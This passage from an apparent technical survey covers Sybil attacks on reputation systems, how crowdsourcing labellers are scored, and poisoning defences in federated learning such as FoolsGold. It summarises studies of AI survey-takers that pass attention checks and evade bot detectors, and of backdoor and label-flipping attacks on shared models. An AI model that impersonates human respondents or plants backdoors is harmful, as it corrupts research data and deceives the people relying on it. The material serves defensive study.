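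The other is a Sybil attack on the 10% of downloads set aside for peers with a score of zero. The attacker floods this group with new identities and replaces each one after it supplies a bad file. If 990 false newcomers compete with 10 honest ones, the honest ones receive about 0.1% of all downloads between them and can rarely earn a score. Kamvar and colleagues propose making each new identity solve a puzzle that is hard for computers, such as reading distorted text. AI systems can now solve many such puzzles, so this would no longer be much of an obstacle to an attacker.

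### Multiplying trust with false peers

*Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets* (Traupman, 2007) disputes the claim that EigenTrust resists collusion. In a simulated marketplace, a single false account measurably raised an attacker's EigenTrust score, and 50 false accounts more than doubled it. These results are compatible with Kamvar's because a ring of false peers multiplies whatever trust it receives from outside. Kamvar's attackers supplied only bad files and received very little trust, while an attacker who has earned some honestly has more to multiply.

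In the four-peer example, suppose that C has no partner and rates nobody. EigenTrust then passes all of C's trust to the pre-trusted peer, and C's final score is 0.034. Creating D raises C's score to 0.084, about two and a half times as much, although no honest peer has changed its ratings. The walker that reaches C now usually goes to D and comes straight back, so C gets counted again. D also has its own score of 0.067, which C's owner can use to supply more bad files.

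The false peers' combined score has a limit. In each round they receive some trust from honest peers and lose a fraction *a* of what they hold. When the scores settle, these two amounts are equal, so the combined score is the trust received per round divided by *a*. In the example, B sends C 0.030 per round and *a* is 0.2, so the combined score is 0.030/0.2 = 0.15. Adding more false peers doesn't raise it unless honest peers send them more trust.

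This limit depends on the anchor. If the returned trust went to all peers equally, every new identity would start with a little trust, and an attacker could collect any amount by creating more identities. The anchor can also become a weakness. In Traupman's simulations, false accounts created by a pre-trusted member scored nine times as high on average as those created by an ordinary user. Even without false accounts, dishonest members of the pre-trusted set outscored honest outsiders who had made few transactions, so a minimum score low enough to admit those outsiders would also admit the dishonest members.

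A raw EigenTrust score rises with the number of transactions as well as with honesty. Traupman's *Relative Rank* measures honesty more directly by comparing each user with the best scorers who have received a similar number of ratings. It treats pre-trusted members separately. In Traupman's tests, false accounts did not raise the Relative Rank of attackers outside the pre-trusted set.

### Why a score must treat some peers differently

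Cheng and Friedman proved in 2005 that a symmetric score, one that ignores the peers' names, cannot be Sybil-proof unless it gives every peer the same value.

In the proof, which Tang (2008) sketches in *Informativeness and Incentive Compatibility for Reputation Systems*, the attacker duplicates the network. Suppose there are four peers, where peer 1 is the attacker and peer 4 has the highest score. Peer 1 creates three false peers, 2′, 3′ and 4′, and copies onto them all the links that the real peers have with one another and with peer 1. The network now has two identical halves that meet at peer 1. Swapping the halves changes only the names, so a symmetric score must give 4′ the same value as 4. The attacker, who ranked below peer 4, now controls an identity that ties with it.

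The attacker doesn't need any new ratings from honest peers, and the copying takes almost no effort when identities are free. Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, gives a stronger version of the theorem, in which no symmetric ranking is safe even if the attacker can add only one identity.

EigenTrust is a borderline case of symmetry. Traupman calls it symmetric because every user sees the same scores, but a false copy of a pre-trusted peer isn't itself pre-trusted, so the duplication argument doesn't apply directly. EigenTrust is still open to Sybil attacks, as peer D's effect on C's score shows. Treating some peers differently is therefore not enough to make a score Sybil-proof, although it is necessary.

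Cheng and Friedman also found scores that an attacker can't raise by creating false peers. These scores are based on the paths of trust that lead to a peer from one chosen starting peer, and they meet three conditions: adding a path never lowers a peer's score, lengthening a path never increases its value, and splitting a path in two never increases the combined value. Honest peers may link to the attacker but not to its false peers, so every path to a false peer must first pass through the attacker. Each such path therefore extends or splits a path the attacker already had, and under these conditions it can't be worth more.

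### Maximum flow

One such score uses *maximum flow*. Each link acts as a pipe whose capacity is how much one peer trusts another. A peer's score is the most that could flow to it from the starting peer at one time.

Suppose the starting peer assigns a trust of 5 to each of two honest peers. One of them assigns 2 to an attacker, M, and the other assigns 1, so M scores 3. M then creates 100 false peers and gives every link among them a capacity of 1,000. None of them can score more than 3, whatever the size and shape of the false network, because any trust that reaches them must pass through the two links from the honest peers to M.

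M can still improve its rank by lowering other peers' scores. Suppose the starting peer trusts M with 5 and an honest peer, X, with 3, and M also trusts X with 3. X then scores 6 and M scores 5. If M withdraws its trust in X, X falls to 3 and M overtakes it. Loiseau lists maximum flow as protecting a peer's score but not its rank. Stannat and colleagues count it as protecting both, but in their model attackers only add links and never withdraw them. Scoring each peer by its shortest path from the start would prevent this attack, since the longer path through M would not add to X's score. But it would also ignore the evidence on other paths. Tang likewise finds that, across reputation systems, those that best resist manipulation tend to use the least information.

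Adding up the scores causes a more serious problem. Each of M's 100 false peers scores 3 when measured separately, because each calculation reuses the same two honest links. If these scores are used as vote weights, M's total weight is 300. To prevent this, the operator has to measure all the voters at once, so that they compete for the same capacity. *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting* (Tran, Min and colleagues, 2009) describes a system called SumUp that does this. It limits the number of false votes to the number of links from honest users to the attacker. With two such links, M would get about two votes, however many accounts it had.

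The difficulty of an attack then depends on how hard it is to gain an honest peer's trust, rather than how hard it is to obtain an identity. Gaining trust can be easy in a file-sharing network, because every good file an attacker supplies adds to its capacity. A link may also represent a payment, as in maximum-flow ratings for AI agents in 2026.

The same limits apply to honest peers. An excellent supplier connected to the network only through one link of capacity 1 cannot score above 1, and an honest newcomer without links scores zero. The calculation is also slow on large networks. Traupman notes that the fastest general method's running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of peers multiplied by the number of links.

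### MeritRank

In *MeritRank*, Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022) try to limit the profit from Sybil attacks instead of preventing them. They conjecture that no reputation system can at once handle every kind of contribution, do without trusted authorities and fully resist Sybil attacks, so they give up full resistance. MeritRank is meant for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), online groups that use blockchains to make decisions and pay contributors from a common fund.

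The method is *Sybil-tolerant* if an attacker's false identities never gain more than c times the reputation the attacker earned by honest work, however many identities there are. For example, if rewards are proportional to reputation and c is 3, a member whose honest work earns 1% of the fund could collect at most another 3% through false identities. That is a large loss to fraud, but the attacker can't take more without contributing more.

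MeritRank starts from a chosen seed and divides each member's trust among the people they rate, much as EigenTrust does. Dividing trust stops an attacker from using one honest link at full strength for many false identities. MeritRank also offers three kinds of decay.

*Transitivity decay* ends a random walk with probability α at each step. If an attacker arranges its false identities in a long chain and α is 0.4, the first identity receives 60% of the attacker's score, the second 36%, and so on. Even an endless chain would collect only 1.5 times the attacker's own score, compared with nine times that score at α = 0.1. A high α also lowers the scores of honest members far from the seed, since at 0.4 only 13% of walks last for four steps.

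*Connectivity decay* penalises members who depend on a single contact. If the share of walks to a member that pass through the same intermediary exceeds a threshold, the system multiplies the member's score by 1 − β. This penalises false identities because they usually reach the rest of the network only through the attacker. An honest newcomer whom only one established member has rated receives the same penalty, losing half their score when β is 0.5.

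*Epoch decay* reduces the value of old ratings by a fraction γ each period, so no peer can rely on past work forever.

Nasrulin and colleagues tested these rules on almost three years of posts, replies, likes and votes from the forum of MakerDAO, a large DAO. The data covered 2,057 users and 35,853 links. They simulated an attacker who started among the ten most reputable members and repeated the attack every week. The test was demanding because the seed trusted those same ten members. Transitivity decay limited the attacker's gain, however many false identities were added, and connectivity decay reduced it further. They attribute the complete elimination of the gain to β = 0, but in their formula that setting imposes no penalty. Setting β = 1 removes the false identities' scores, but it also removes the honest newcomer's.

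Epoch decay made the attack more profitable because it reduces the weight of old ratings relative to new ones. An attacker can create new identities with new ratings every week, but honest members cannot so easily replace years of accumulated ratings.

Nasrulin and colleagues measured the harm to honest members by how far each rule moved scores from their original values. Connectivity decay moved them less than transitivity decay did. However, the original scores may not have been accurate, and a small average change can include a large loss for the few members who depend on one contact. The experiment therefore gives little evidence of how often the rules penalize honest newcomers.

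### Why links have to last

All these methods treat a rating as a link between two identities, which is useful only while the system can recognise both. A peer that changes its name loses every rating it has received. If a peer leaves, the peers it vouched for may lose their only path to the anchor.

The EigenTrust simulations did not test how well the scores work when identities are short-lived. Ordinary good peers went offline part of the time but came back under the same identities, and the pre-trusted peers were always online. The published results also leave out the initial period before the scores settled, and in a network with high churn many peers would never get past it.

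Churn breaks long chains of trust more often than short ones. If the starting peer is permanent but a random tenth of the others leave in every round, a direct link from it to another peer has a 59% chance of lasting five rounds. A path through two intermediaries lasts only if three peers all stay, which has a 21% chance. A network with many alternative paths can withstand these losses, but newcomers usually have only one or two paths.

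The operator could keep the ratings of peers that have left. This preserves the paths, but the system then relies on raters whose current behaviour nobody can check, and an attacker who takes over an abandoned account inherits its links. Quickly discarding old ratings avoids these risks but has the same problem as epoch decay in MeritRank.

People who cast one vote and never return have no incoming links, so EigenTrust, maximum flow and MeritRank would each give them a score of zero, whether they were honest or not.

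## Paid labellers with little or no record

Platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) pay people small sums to label images, judge texts or answer surveys. Many workers do a few tasks and leave. They don't rate or pay one another, so there are no links between them from which to infer trust. But the *requester*, who pays for the labels, usually gives each task to several workers and can compare their answers.

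### Estimating accuracy without known answers

If requesters knew the right answers, they could count each worker's mistakes. If they knew each worker's accuracy, they could weight the labels and work out the right answers. At the start they know neither. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, met this problem in patient records and solved it by estimating the two in alternation. Ipeirotis (2011) sets out the method as a loop:

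1. Take the majority label for each task as its provisional answer.
2. Estimate each worker's error rates by comparing their labels with the provisional answers.
3. Work out new provisional answers, giving more weight to workers with lower error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the answers settle.

The weights in step 3 follow from the estimated accuracy. Suppose a worker is right with probability p, and "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand. A "yes" from this worker multiplies the odds of "yes" by p/(1 − p). If workers make their mistakes independently, these factors multiply, so their logarithms add up, and each label gets the weight

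w = ln(p / (1 − p))

An accuracy of 0.9 gives a weight of 2.20, and 0.6 gives 0.41. A worker who guesses at random gets zero. Below 0.5 the weight is negative, so the worker's "yes" counts as evidence for "no".

In the following example, five workers say whether each of eight photos shows a wolf. A and B know the animals well, while C, D and E are careless.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
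| Truth | Y | Y | Y | Y | N | N | N | N |
| A | Y | Y | Y | Y | N | N | N | N |
| B | Y | Y | Y | Y | N | N | N | N |
| C | N | Y | Y | Y | Y | N | N | Y |
| D | Y | N | Y | Y | N | Y | N | Y |
| E | Y | Y | N | Y | N | N | Y | Y |
| Majority | Y | Y | Y | Y | N | N | N | Y |

The majority is wrong about photo 8. The estimated accuracy is the number of agreements plus 1, all divided by 10, which keeps a short record from looking perfect.

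| Worker | Round 1: agreements | Accuracy | Weight | Round 2: agreements | Accuracy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 7 | 0.8 | 1.39 | 8 | 0.9 | 2.20 |
| C, D, E | 6 | 0.7 | 0.85 | 5 | 0.6 | 0.41 |

In round 1, the two "no" votes on photo 8 have a total weight of 2.77 and the three "yes" votes have a total weight of 2.54, so the provisional answer changes to "no". A and B agree with the corrected answers every time, and the others only five times. In round 2, "no" wins by 4.39 to 1.22, and nothing changes after that.

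This version picks one answer per photo in each round. Dawid and Skene's method keeps probabilities instead, so its estimates change more gradually. With the same starting figures, it would put the probability of "no" for photo 8 at 56% after the first round and 83% after the second.

The full model also estimates a separate error rate for each true category. Ipeirotis gives the example of a worker who labelled almost every website G, including 99.9% of true G sites and 99.2% of true X sites. On a set of mostly G sites, this worker's overall accuracy would be high, but a G label from them has a weight of only 0.008. The method can still use their rare X labels, which are about 16 times as likely on a true X site as on a true G site.

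### When the majority is wrong

Now suppose C, D and E agree to give the wrong answer for every photo, while A and B label as before. The majority is then wrong on all eight photos. A and B never agree with it, so their estimated accuracy is 0.1 and their weight is −2.20, while the colluders have an estimated accuracy of 0.9 and a weight of 2.20. Because A and B have negative weights, their honest labels also count towards the false answer, which has a total weight of 11 for each photo, and further rounds don't change this.

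No calculation on the labels alone could do better, because three liars and two honest workers produce the same table as three honest workers and two liars would if the right answers were reversed. To choose between these explanations, the method has to assume most workers are honest.

The method can also fail when every worker is honest. Suppose all five do their best, but C, D and E mistake the huskies in photos 6, 7 and 8 for wolves. They get the other five photos right. A and B now agree with the majority five times and score 0.6, the same score C, D and E got for being careless in the first example. C, D and E score 0.9, and they outvote A and B on each husky photo by 6.59 to 0.81. A requester who dismissed the lowest scorers would lose the only two workers who can recognise a husky. The method fails here because it treats one shared misconception as three independent observations.

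Later methods no longer assume that all workers make mistakes independently, but they still need a majority who do. *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries* (2018) gives a method that estimates workers' error rates correctly even when almost half of them collude perfectly. X's Community Notes relies on a different kind of agreement, between opposed groups.

### Penalties for disagreement

A table of error rates can describe a worker who always says "yes", but not one who labels the first few tasks carefully and guesses the rest, or who lies only about chosen items. *Reputation-based Worker Filtering in Crowdsourcing* (Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman, 2014) proposed a method that makes no assumption about what adversaries do. It removes workers whose labels are unusual, and the requester can then apply Dawid and Skene's method, or any other, to the remaining labels.

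In the *soft penalty* version, each disputed task carries two penalty points. The workers who said "yes" share one equally, and those who said "no" share the other, so a worker who is alone in their answer gets a whole point. A worker's score is their average penalty over all the disputed tasks they labelled. In the first wolf example, A and B get 0.29 and C, D and E get 0.48, which is the right order. When the three collude on every photo, they get 0.33 each and the honest pair get 0.50 each.

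Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman (2017), in *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, worked out when the soft penalty succeeds against workers who always say "yes". The share of honest workers multiplied by their average accuracy must exceed one half. If honest workers are right 80% of the time, more than 62.5% of all workers must be honest. The requirement is stricter when most true answers are "yes", because always saying "yes" is then usually right. With enough labels per worker, the method catches nearly all of these adversaries, but it still flags honest people with low accuracy.

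The *hard penalty* deals with colluders who outnumber honest workers on particular tasks. For each disputed task, it gives one whole point to a single "yes" voter and another to a single "no" voter, spreading the points as evenly as possible across workers, and then totals each worker's points. For example, 50 honest workers might each label six photos from a set of 100 without error, so that every photo gets three honest labels, while four colluders label all 100 wrongly. The colluders win every majority vote by four to three, and they look better than the honest workers under the soft penalty because theirs is lower, at 0.25 against 0.33. Under the hard penalty, the four colluders share 100 points, or 25 each, while the 50 honest workers share the other 100, or two each.

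Jagabathula and colleagues prove that if the method settles each dispute in favour of the voter with fewer points, the number of tasks that k adversaries can corrupt is at most the combined points of the 2k most heavily penalised honest workers. The proof assumes that these honest workers make no mistakes and that every task has at least one correct label. In the example, the four colluders can corrupt at most 16 of the 100 photos. Some damage is unavoidable under any rule that ignores workers' names, because the k adversaries can pick k honest workers and contradict them on every task. Where nobody else has labelled a task, both answers have equal support and the requester can only guess.

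The hard penalty depends on identities being scarce. If the same attackers spread their 400 false labels over 50 accounts, each account gets two points, no more than an honest worker gets. Jagabathula and colleagues expect payment to make this harder, since each account needs financial credentials. But people can sell their accounts. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that the researcher Litman found Facebook posts in which people bought and sold MTurk worker numbers.

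Jagabathula and colleagues tested the method on five real datasets, repeatedly removing the worker with the highest penalty. These are the percentages of correct answers before and after using the hard penalty, with the number of workers removed in brackets:

| Dataset | Workers | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene for two categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 164 | 91.9 → 92.5 (3) | 93.0 → 93.3 (5) |
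| Order of events in a text | 76 | 93.9 → 94.4 (5) | 94.1, no gain |
| Relevance of documents, first set | 68 | 74.3 → 80.5 (2) | 70.2 → 81.2 (6) |
| Relevance of documents, second set | 386 | 64.2 → 67.8 (10) | 67.0 → 68.6 (9) |
| Mood of tweets | 66 | 69.6 → 73.3 (1) | 71.2 → 71.7 (1) |

The gains are largest where the crowd's labelling was poor. In the first relevance set, about 30% of the workers had given the same answer to everything. However, the figures are the best results from removing between one and ten workers, and a requester who doesn't know the right answers can't tell how many to remove. Averaged over the possible stopping points and six ways of combining labels, the hard penalty matched or improved accuracy 70% of the time and reduced it the other 30%. The researchers also dropped everyone with fewer than three labels beforehand, because so few labels reveal little about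 a worker, so the method gives these workers no score.

Some of those removed were probably honest. Four workers in the tweet dataset were accurate on only one of the two kinds of tweet, possibly because they read moods differently from most people. In simulations with 100 workers, about 30 of them adversaries, the method removed ten. Depending on the set-up, 6% to 30% of those removed were honest workers with at least 85% accuracy.

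Removing workers can also waste information. When the adversaries in a 2014 simulation were prolific and always lied, filtering out 15 workers caused Dawid and Skene's method to produce 49% more wrong answers. Jagabathula and colleagues explain that the method had been turning the lies into correct answers by giving the liars negative weights.

### A few ratings by the requester

Requesters don't need an honest majority if they judge a few items themselves. In the example where C, D and E always lie, the workers split into two camps, and the requester could tell which to believe by checking any one photo. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) turns this idea into a method that works even when most workers are adversaries.

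Suppose n workers rate n items on a scale from 0 to 1, and the requester wants to find the best fraction β of the items. At least a fraction α of the workers are reliable. Reliable workers roughly agree with one another, so they form a cluster of at least αn people. There can be at most 1/α separate clusters of that size. If a fifth of the workers are reliable, there are at most five candidate clusters, and the requester can check each against ratings they made themselves.

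The clusters are hard to find because two workers who each rate a few random items have probably rated none in common. The method therefore uses the pattern across the whole table of ratings instead of comparing workers in pairs. It fills in the missing ratings by looking for a complete table with a simple structure, in which many workers share the same list of top items. Every worker's list has the same length, so a spammer can't gain influence by giving top marks to half the items.

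Steinhardt and colleagues prove that, with at least 99% probability, the chosen items are on average no more than ε worse than the true best, provided that

- each worker rates at least a constant times 1/(βα³ε⁴) items, and
- the requester rates at least a constant times log(1/(αβε))/(βε²) items.

Neither number depends on n. A requester with a million items needs to check no more of them than one with ten thousand.

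The adversaries may collude and may know how every reliable worker behaves. But the reliable workers must make their errors independently and broadly share the requester's ranking of the items, though some can be harsher than others. The system assigns items at random, so the method doesn't apply to sites where people choose what to review. The requester rates last so the adversaries can't react to those ratings.

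When fewer than half the workers are reliable, the task is impossible without the requester's ratings, because the adversaries could copy the reliable workers' behaviour but swap the items around, producing a second cluster that looks just as consistent.

The bound describes how the number of ratings grows and is far from a practical guide. With α and β both at one half, ε at 0.2 and the unstated constants set to 1, the requester rates about 150 items but each worker rates 10,000. Steinhardt and colleagues think the workers' figure could probably be lower. As it stands, the guarantee doesn't apply to people who leave after twenty tasks. Easily created accounts make matters worse, because α is the share of accounts that are reliable. If half the accounts are reliable and the attackers multiply theirs by ten, α falls to 1/11 and the required ratings per worker rise 166-fold.

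### Test questions and attention checks

A more common anchor is a set of test questions with known answers, mixed in with the real tasks. A trusted dataset serves a similar purpose in federated learning. Like other anchors, test questions work even if most labellers are dishonest.

The number of test questions a requester needs depends on how well the test must separate good workers from guessers. The table compares workers who answer yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time with workers who guess at random.

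| Questions | Pass mark | Good workers who fail | Guessers who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 8.1% | 18.8% |
| 10 | 8 | 7.0% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 15 | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| 25 | 19 | 0.9% | 0.7% |

It takes 25 questions to bring both errors below 1%. That adds little work for someone who labels 1,000 images, but it is more than the whole job for someone who labels 20. Questions with four options are more efficient. If workers must get four out of five right, only 1.6% of guessers pass. *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Steyvers and Ihler) studies how many test questions to use when workers estimate quantities such as prices and each test question replaces a useful one.

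The base rate matters here too. If only 5% of workers are guessers, nearly six in ten of those who fail the ten-question test are good workers.

Test questions have to look like ordinary tasks, or workers will answer those carefully and guess on the rest. They also don't suit work with many acceptable answers, such as translating a paragraph or drawing a picture, two examples from Steinhardt and colleagues.

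Opinion surveys have no right answers, so researchers use *attention checks* instead, such as an instruction to select "disagree" on a certain line. Passing one shows only that the respondent read the question. This used to be a useful sign of a conscientious human, because inattentive people and simple bots often failed.

### AI systems that pass the checks

In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (PNAS, 2025), Westwood built an AI survey-taker from OpenAI's o4-mini model. The program gave each simulated respondent an age, sex, education, income, home state and party, and recorded earlier answers to keep later ones consistent. It imitated human reading times, mouse movements and typing errors. It used the same prompt, about 500 words long, for every survey.

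Westwood gave it 20 attention checks from the research literature, 300 times each. It made 10 mistakes in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. Questions meant to expose a machine by its abilities were no more effective. When asked to write computer code or recite the US Constitution, it always declined, as most people would. Across all such tasks, it declined 97.7% of the time. Another question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first digits of pi. It typed 17 every time, and so did seven of the nine models Westwood tried.

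Westwood also calculated that between 10 and 52 of these fake respondents would have been enough to reverse which candidate was ahead in each of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign. The polls had about 1,600 respondents on average. Westwood did not test this on a live poll, where an attacker would still need accounts on the survey panel, and the panel would have to select them.

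Even small models can pass a survey's attention checks. In *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control in Online Surveys*, Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026) ran three freely available models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on a single computer. In 600 attempts at a survey built for the experiment, the models passed all the attention checks on its text and image pages. The survey's web code helped them by specifying what kind of answer each field accepted.

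Researchers disagree about how often this happens in real surveys. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people in July and August 2025 and recorded their keystrokes, pasting and tab switching. They suspected fewer than 10% of participants on Prolific, a survey platform, of using a language model for at least one written answer, but more than 80% on MTurk. The MTurk workers all had at least 100 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98%, so screening by the platform's reputation score had not excluded them. Xu and Malkin saw people pasting in text but no AI agents filling in surveys by themselves, though such agents were not yet widely available. They had no independent proof of who had used AI.

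According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, a 2026 study funded by Prolific flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as automated, and about 16% of 400 from MTurk. The flagged responses were of poor quality, which suggests old-fashioned bots rather than chatbots, which did better than people on the same survey. Prolific's detector had caught all 125 AI-completed surveys in a trial and wrongly flagged none of 124 human ones. But the 125 came from only five AI systems, so the trial is weak evidence about agents designed to escape detection. Westwood objects that outsiders can't check the detector because Prolific has not released it. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood overstates the danger by treating different risks as one. One member of that group works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

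Researchers who collect written answers have few dependable ways to detect or prevent AI-generated ones. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed 100 of these researchers, and 44 had noticed AI-generated responses. Most of the 44 had recognised the writing style, and only five used automated detectors. Asking people not to use AI seems to help on some platforms. Xu and Malkin found no suspected use among the 50 Prolific participants who were asked not to use it. Blocking copy and paste on MTurk lowered the quality of the answers.

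Behaviour during the session may reveal more than the text. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, compared human answers to three real surveys with answers from several AI models. Existing text detectors easily caught simple uses of AI but did little better than chance against agents that imitated a whole respondent. The probability of ranking an AI respondent as more suspicious than a human one was 0.14 higher with a combination of behavioural clues than with the best existing detector. However, an attacker can suppress any single clue by telling the agent to avoid it.

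In labelling tasks, AI answers also break the assumption that workers make mistakes independently. Suppose five accounts, each with an estimated accuracy of 80%, all label a photo "yes". Weighting their votes by log-odds gives a 99.9% probability that "yes" is correct. If all five copied their answer from the same model, the probability is only 80%. Their agreement also raises their scores, as it did for the three workers who mistook huskies for wolves. When workers write their answers, comparing the texts may not reveal that they came from the same model. The open-ended answers from Westwood's simulated respondents had an average similarity of about 0.07, on a scale where unrelated texts score 0 and identical ones score 1.

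## Federated learning clients that come and go

Federated learning trains one shared model on data that stay on people's own devices. In each round, a server sends the current model to its *clients*, which may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains the model briefly on its own data and returns an *update*, a list of proposed changes to the model's parameters. The server averages the updates, usually giving more weight to clients that report more data, and starts the next round from the result. Uses include next-word prediction on Google's Gboard keyboard and credit ratings at WeBank (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, *SoK*, 2025). Clients join and leave during training, and the server may select only a sample of them for each round.

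The server in federated learning never sees the data behind an update, whereas a requester who pays for image labels can look at the images. The server therefore can't easily tell a client with mislabelled images from one with unusual images. Some attackers try to ruin the whole model, while others want to cause one specific error. In *label flipping*, the attacker trains on wrong labels, such as pictures of a 1 marked as 7. In a *backdoor* attack, the attacker trains the model to give a chosen answer whenever the input contains a secret pattern.

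Very few clients can be enough for a targeted attack. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, gave each of ten honest clients images of a different digit from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. One malicious client with 1s labelled as 7s made the final model misclassify 36% of 1s as 7s. Two malicious clients raised this to 96%, because they outnumbered the only honest client with 1s.

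### FoolsGold

FoolsGold, by Fung and colleagues, lowers the weight of clients whose updates resemble each other. Fake clients with a common goal send more similar updates than honest clients, whose data differ. The method doesn't require an honest majority or an estimate of the number of attackers.

1. The server adds up all the updates that each client has sent. For client i, the sum is Hᵢ = Σₜ Δᵢ,ₜ.
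2. For each pair of clients, it computes the cosine similarity cᵢⱼ = Hᵢ·Hⱼ / (|Hᵢ| |Hⱼ|). This is 1 if the sums point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Parameters with more influence on the model's answers can count for more.
3. It records each client's closest match, vᵢ = maxⱼ cᵢⱼ.
4. If client j has a closer match than client i does, the server multiplies cᵢⱼ by vᵢ/vⱼ. This "pardoning" protects an honest client that slightly resembles one of the fakes.
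5. Each client gets the weight αᵢ = 1 − maxⱼ cᵢⱼ. The server then divides all the weights by the largest, so at least one client has a weight of 1.
6. It replaces each αᵢ with κ(ln(αᵢ/(1 − αᵢ)) + 0.5), cutting off the result at 0 and 1. Fung and colleagues set κ to 1.
7. It adds Σ αᵢΔᵢ to the model.

Cosine similarity ignores the length of an update, which an attacker can change without changing the update's purpose. Step 6 pushes most weights to either zero or the maximum. If at least one client resembles no other client, a client gets no weight when its highest similarity to another client exceeds about 0.62 after pardoning, and keeps full weight when that similarity is below 0.38.

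Here are three clients training a model with only two parameters:

| Client | Sum of updates | Closest match | After pardoning | Weight after step 5 | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 100) | 0.28, with C | 0.08 | 1 | 1 |
| B | (100, 0) | 0.96, with C | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0 |
| C | (96, 28) | 0.96, with B | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0 |

If one attacker runs B and C, it outnumbers the honest client by two to one and still has no influence.

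In the original tests, on digits, faces, network traffic and product reviews, FoolsGold held off large groups of fake clients, even 990 against ten honest ones. Multi-Krum, an earlier method that drops the updates farthest from the rest, failed once fakes made up more than a third of clients. FoolsGold did worst against a single attacker, who has no accomplice to resemble, so Fung and colleagues suggested combining it with Multi-Krum.

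### Honest clients with similar data

Now suppose B and C belong to two strangers who both photograph birds. Their numbers are the same as before, so FoolsGold ignores both. Fung and colleagues saw errors of this kind. In one test on network traffic, FoolsGold penalised an honest client for resembling the attacker. In another, it completely blocked a backdoor planted by one client, but the model became bad at recognising 7s, which brought its accuracy below 80%.

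Multi-Krum and the median assume the opposite, that an update far from the others is suspicious. This harms honest clients with rare data. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, trained a digit classifier on data in which each digit was half as common as the one before. There were no attackers, but methods based on the median reached only 75% accuracy because they learned the two most common digits and ignored the other eight. *GuardFed* (2025) likewise reports that outlier tests fail when clients' data differ.

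The right interpretation of similarity therefore depends on how much honest clients' data vary, which the server can't see. Platforms that look for correlated raters, such as X's Community Notes, have a similar problem.

FoolsGold can favour an attacker over honest clients. Suppose three honest clients have a similarity of 0.9 with one another and a lone attacker has a similarity of 0 with all of them. The honest clients' weights are 0.1 after step 5 and 0 after step 6, while the attacker's weight is 1. Without the attacker, step 5 would restore the honest clients to full weight. *More is Better (Mostly)* (2022) suggests that something like this explains why FoolsGold failed to stop a single malicious client in tests on graph data.

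### Attackers who avoid looking alike

An attacker who knows the rule can make its clients' updates differ. For example, two fake clients can add random noise that cancels out when the server sums their updates. FoolsGold counters this by comparing only the parameters that matter most to the model. On MNIST, this stopped the attack when the server compared fewer than 10% of the parameters. At 1%, honest clients also began to look alike and accuracy fell.

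An attacker can also have its fakes contribute to the attack only when their similarity is low. Each fake then has less influence, so the attacker needs more of them. In one test, a very cautious attacker needed at least ten fakes for every honest client that opposed it.

Churn makes disguise easier because similarity becomes clearer over time. Suppose each fake's update consists of a part that all the fakes share and a random part twice as long. In a model with many parameters, two fakes' random parts are nearly at right angles, so their similarity after m rounds is about

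1 / (1 + 4/m)

After one round, this is 0.2, and after two it is 0.33, both low enough for the fakes to get full weight. After seven rounds it is 0.64, and the fakes lose all influence. An attacker who replaces its identities every two rounds would therefore keep full weight. The same sum also makes honest clients with similar data look more alike the longer they stay.

Fung and colleagues left step 1 out of most of their experiments, so FoolsGold can work without histories when the fake clients' updates are similar enough in a single round. But when the attackers' updates were noisier, only the version with histories stopped them. The 2020 version, *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings*, distinguishes fake clients that stay ("remainers") from those that leave and rejoin so that the server can't link their actions ("churners"). It presents FoolsGold as a defence only against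 remainers that train on the same data.

Comparing every pair of clients also takes a lot of computation. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) criticises FoolsGold for this and for its memory use. A server would compare 1,225 pairs for 50 clients and about 1.25 billion for 50,000.

### Silencing an honest client by imitation

If resemblance lowers a client's weight, an attacker can reduce an honest client's influence by imitating it. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) tested this with five clients, each holding 90 photographs, mostly of one person. At round 20, a malicious client joined with 50 different photographs of the person who appeared most in one client's data. FoolsGold then reduced the influence of both the malicious client and the client it imitated to almost nothing.

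Pardoning didn't protect the victim because the two clients were each other's closest match. The victim's longer record didn't help either, because cosine similarity ignores the length of the sums. The malicious client only needed photographs similar to the victim's, so it didn't have to see or copy the victim's own.

In this experiment, an attacker tried to find out whether the victim was taking part. If the model's performance on the attacker's own photographs did not improve, FoolsGold had probably found a match, which suggested that the victim was taking part. Guesses made this way were right 85% of the time, compared with 67.5% for a strong attacker who used the model's errors without this method. FoolsGold, a defence against manipulation, therefore revealed information that federated learning is supposed to keep private.

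The attacker uses up one identity for each client it silences. If identities are easy to create, it could silence the only honest client that holds a particular kind of data. Copying has the opposite effect in a plain average. In the Mimic attack, which Zhang and colleagues describe, malicious clients copy one honest client's update so that it counts too much and the others too little.

### A small trusted dataset

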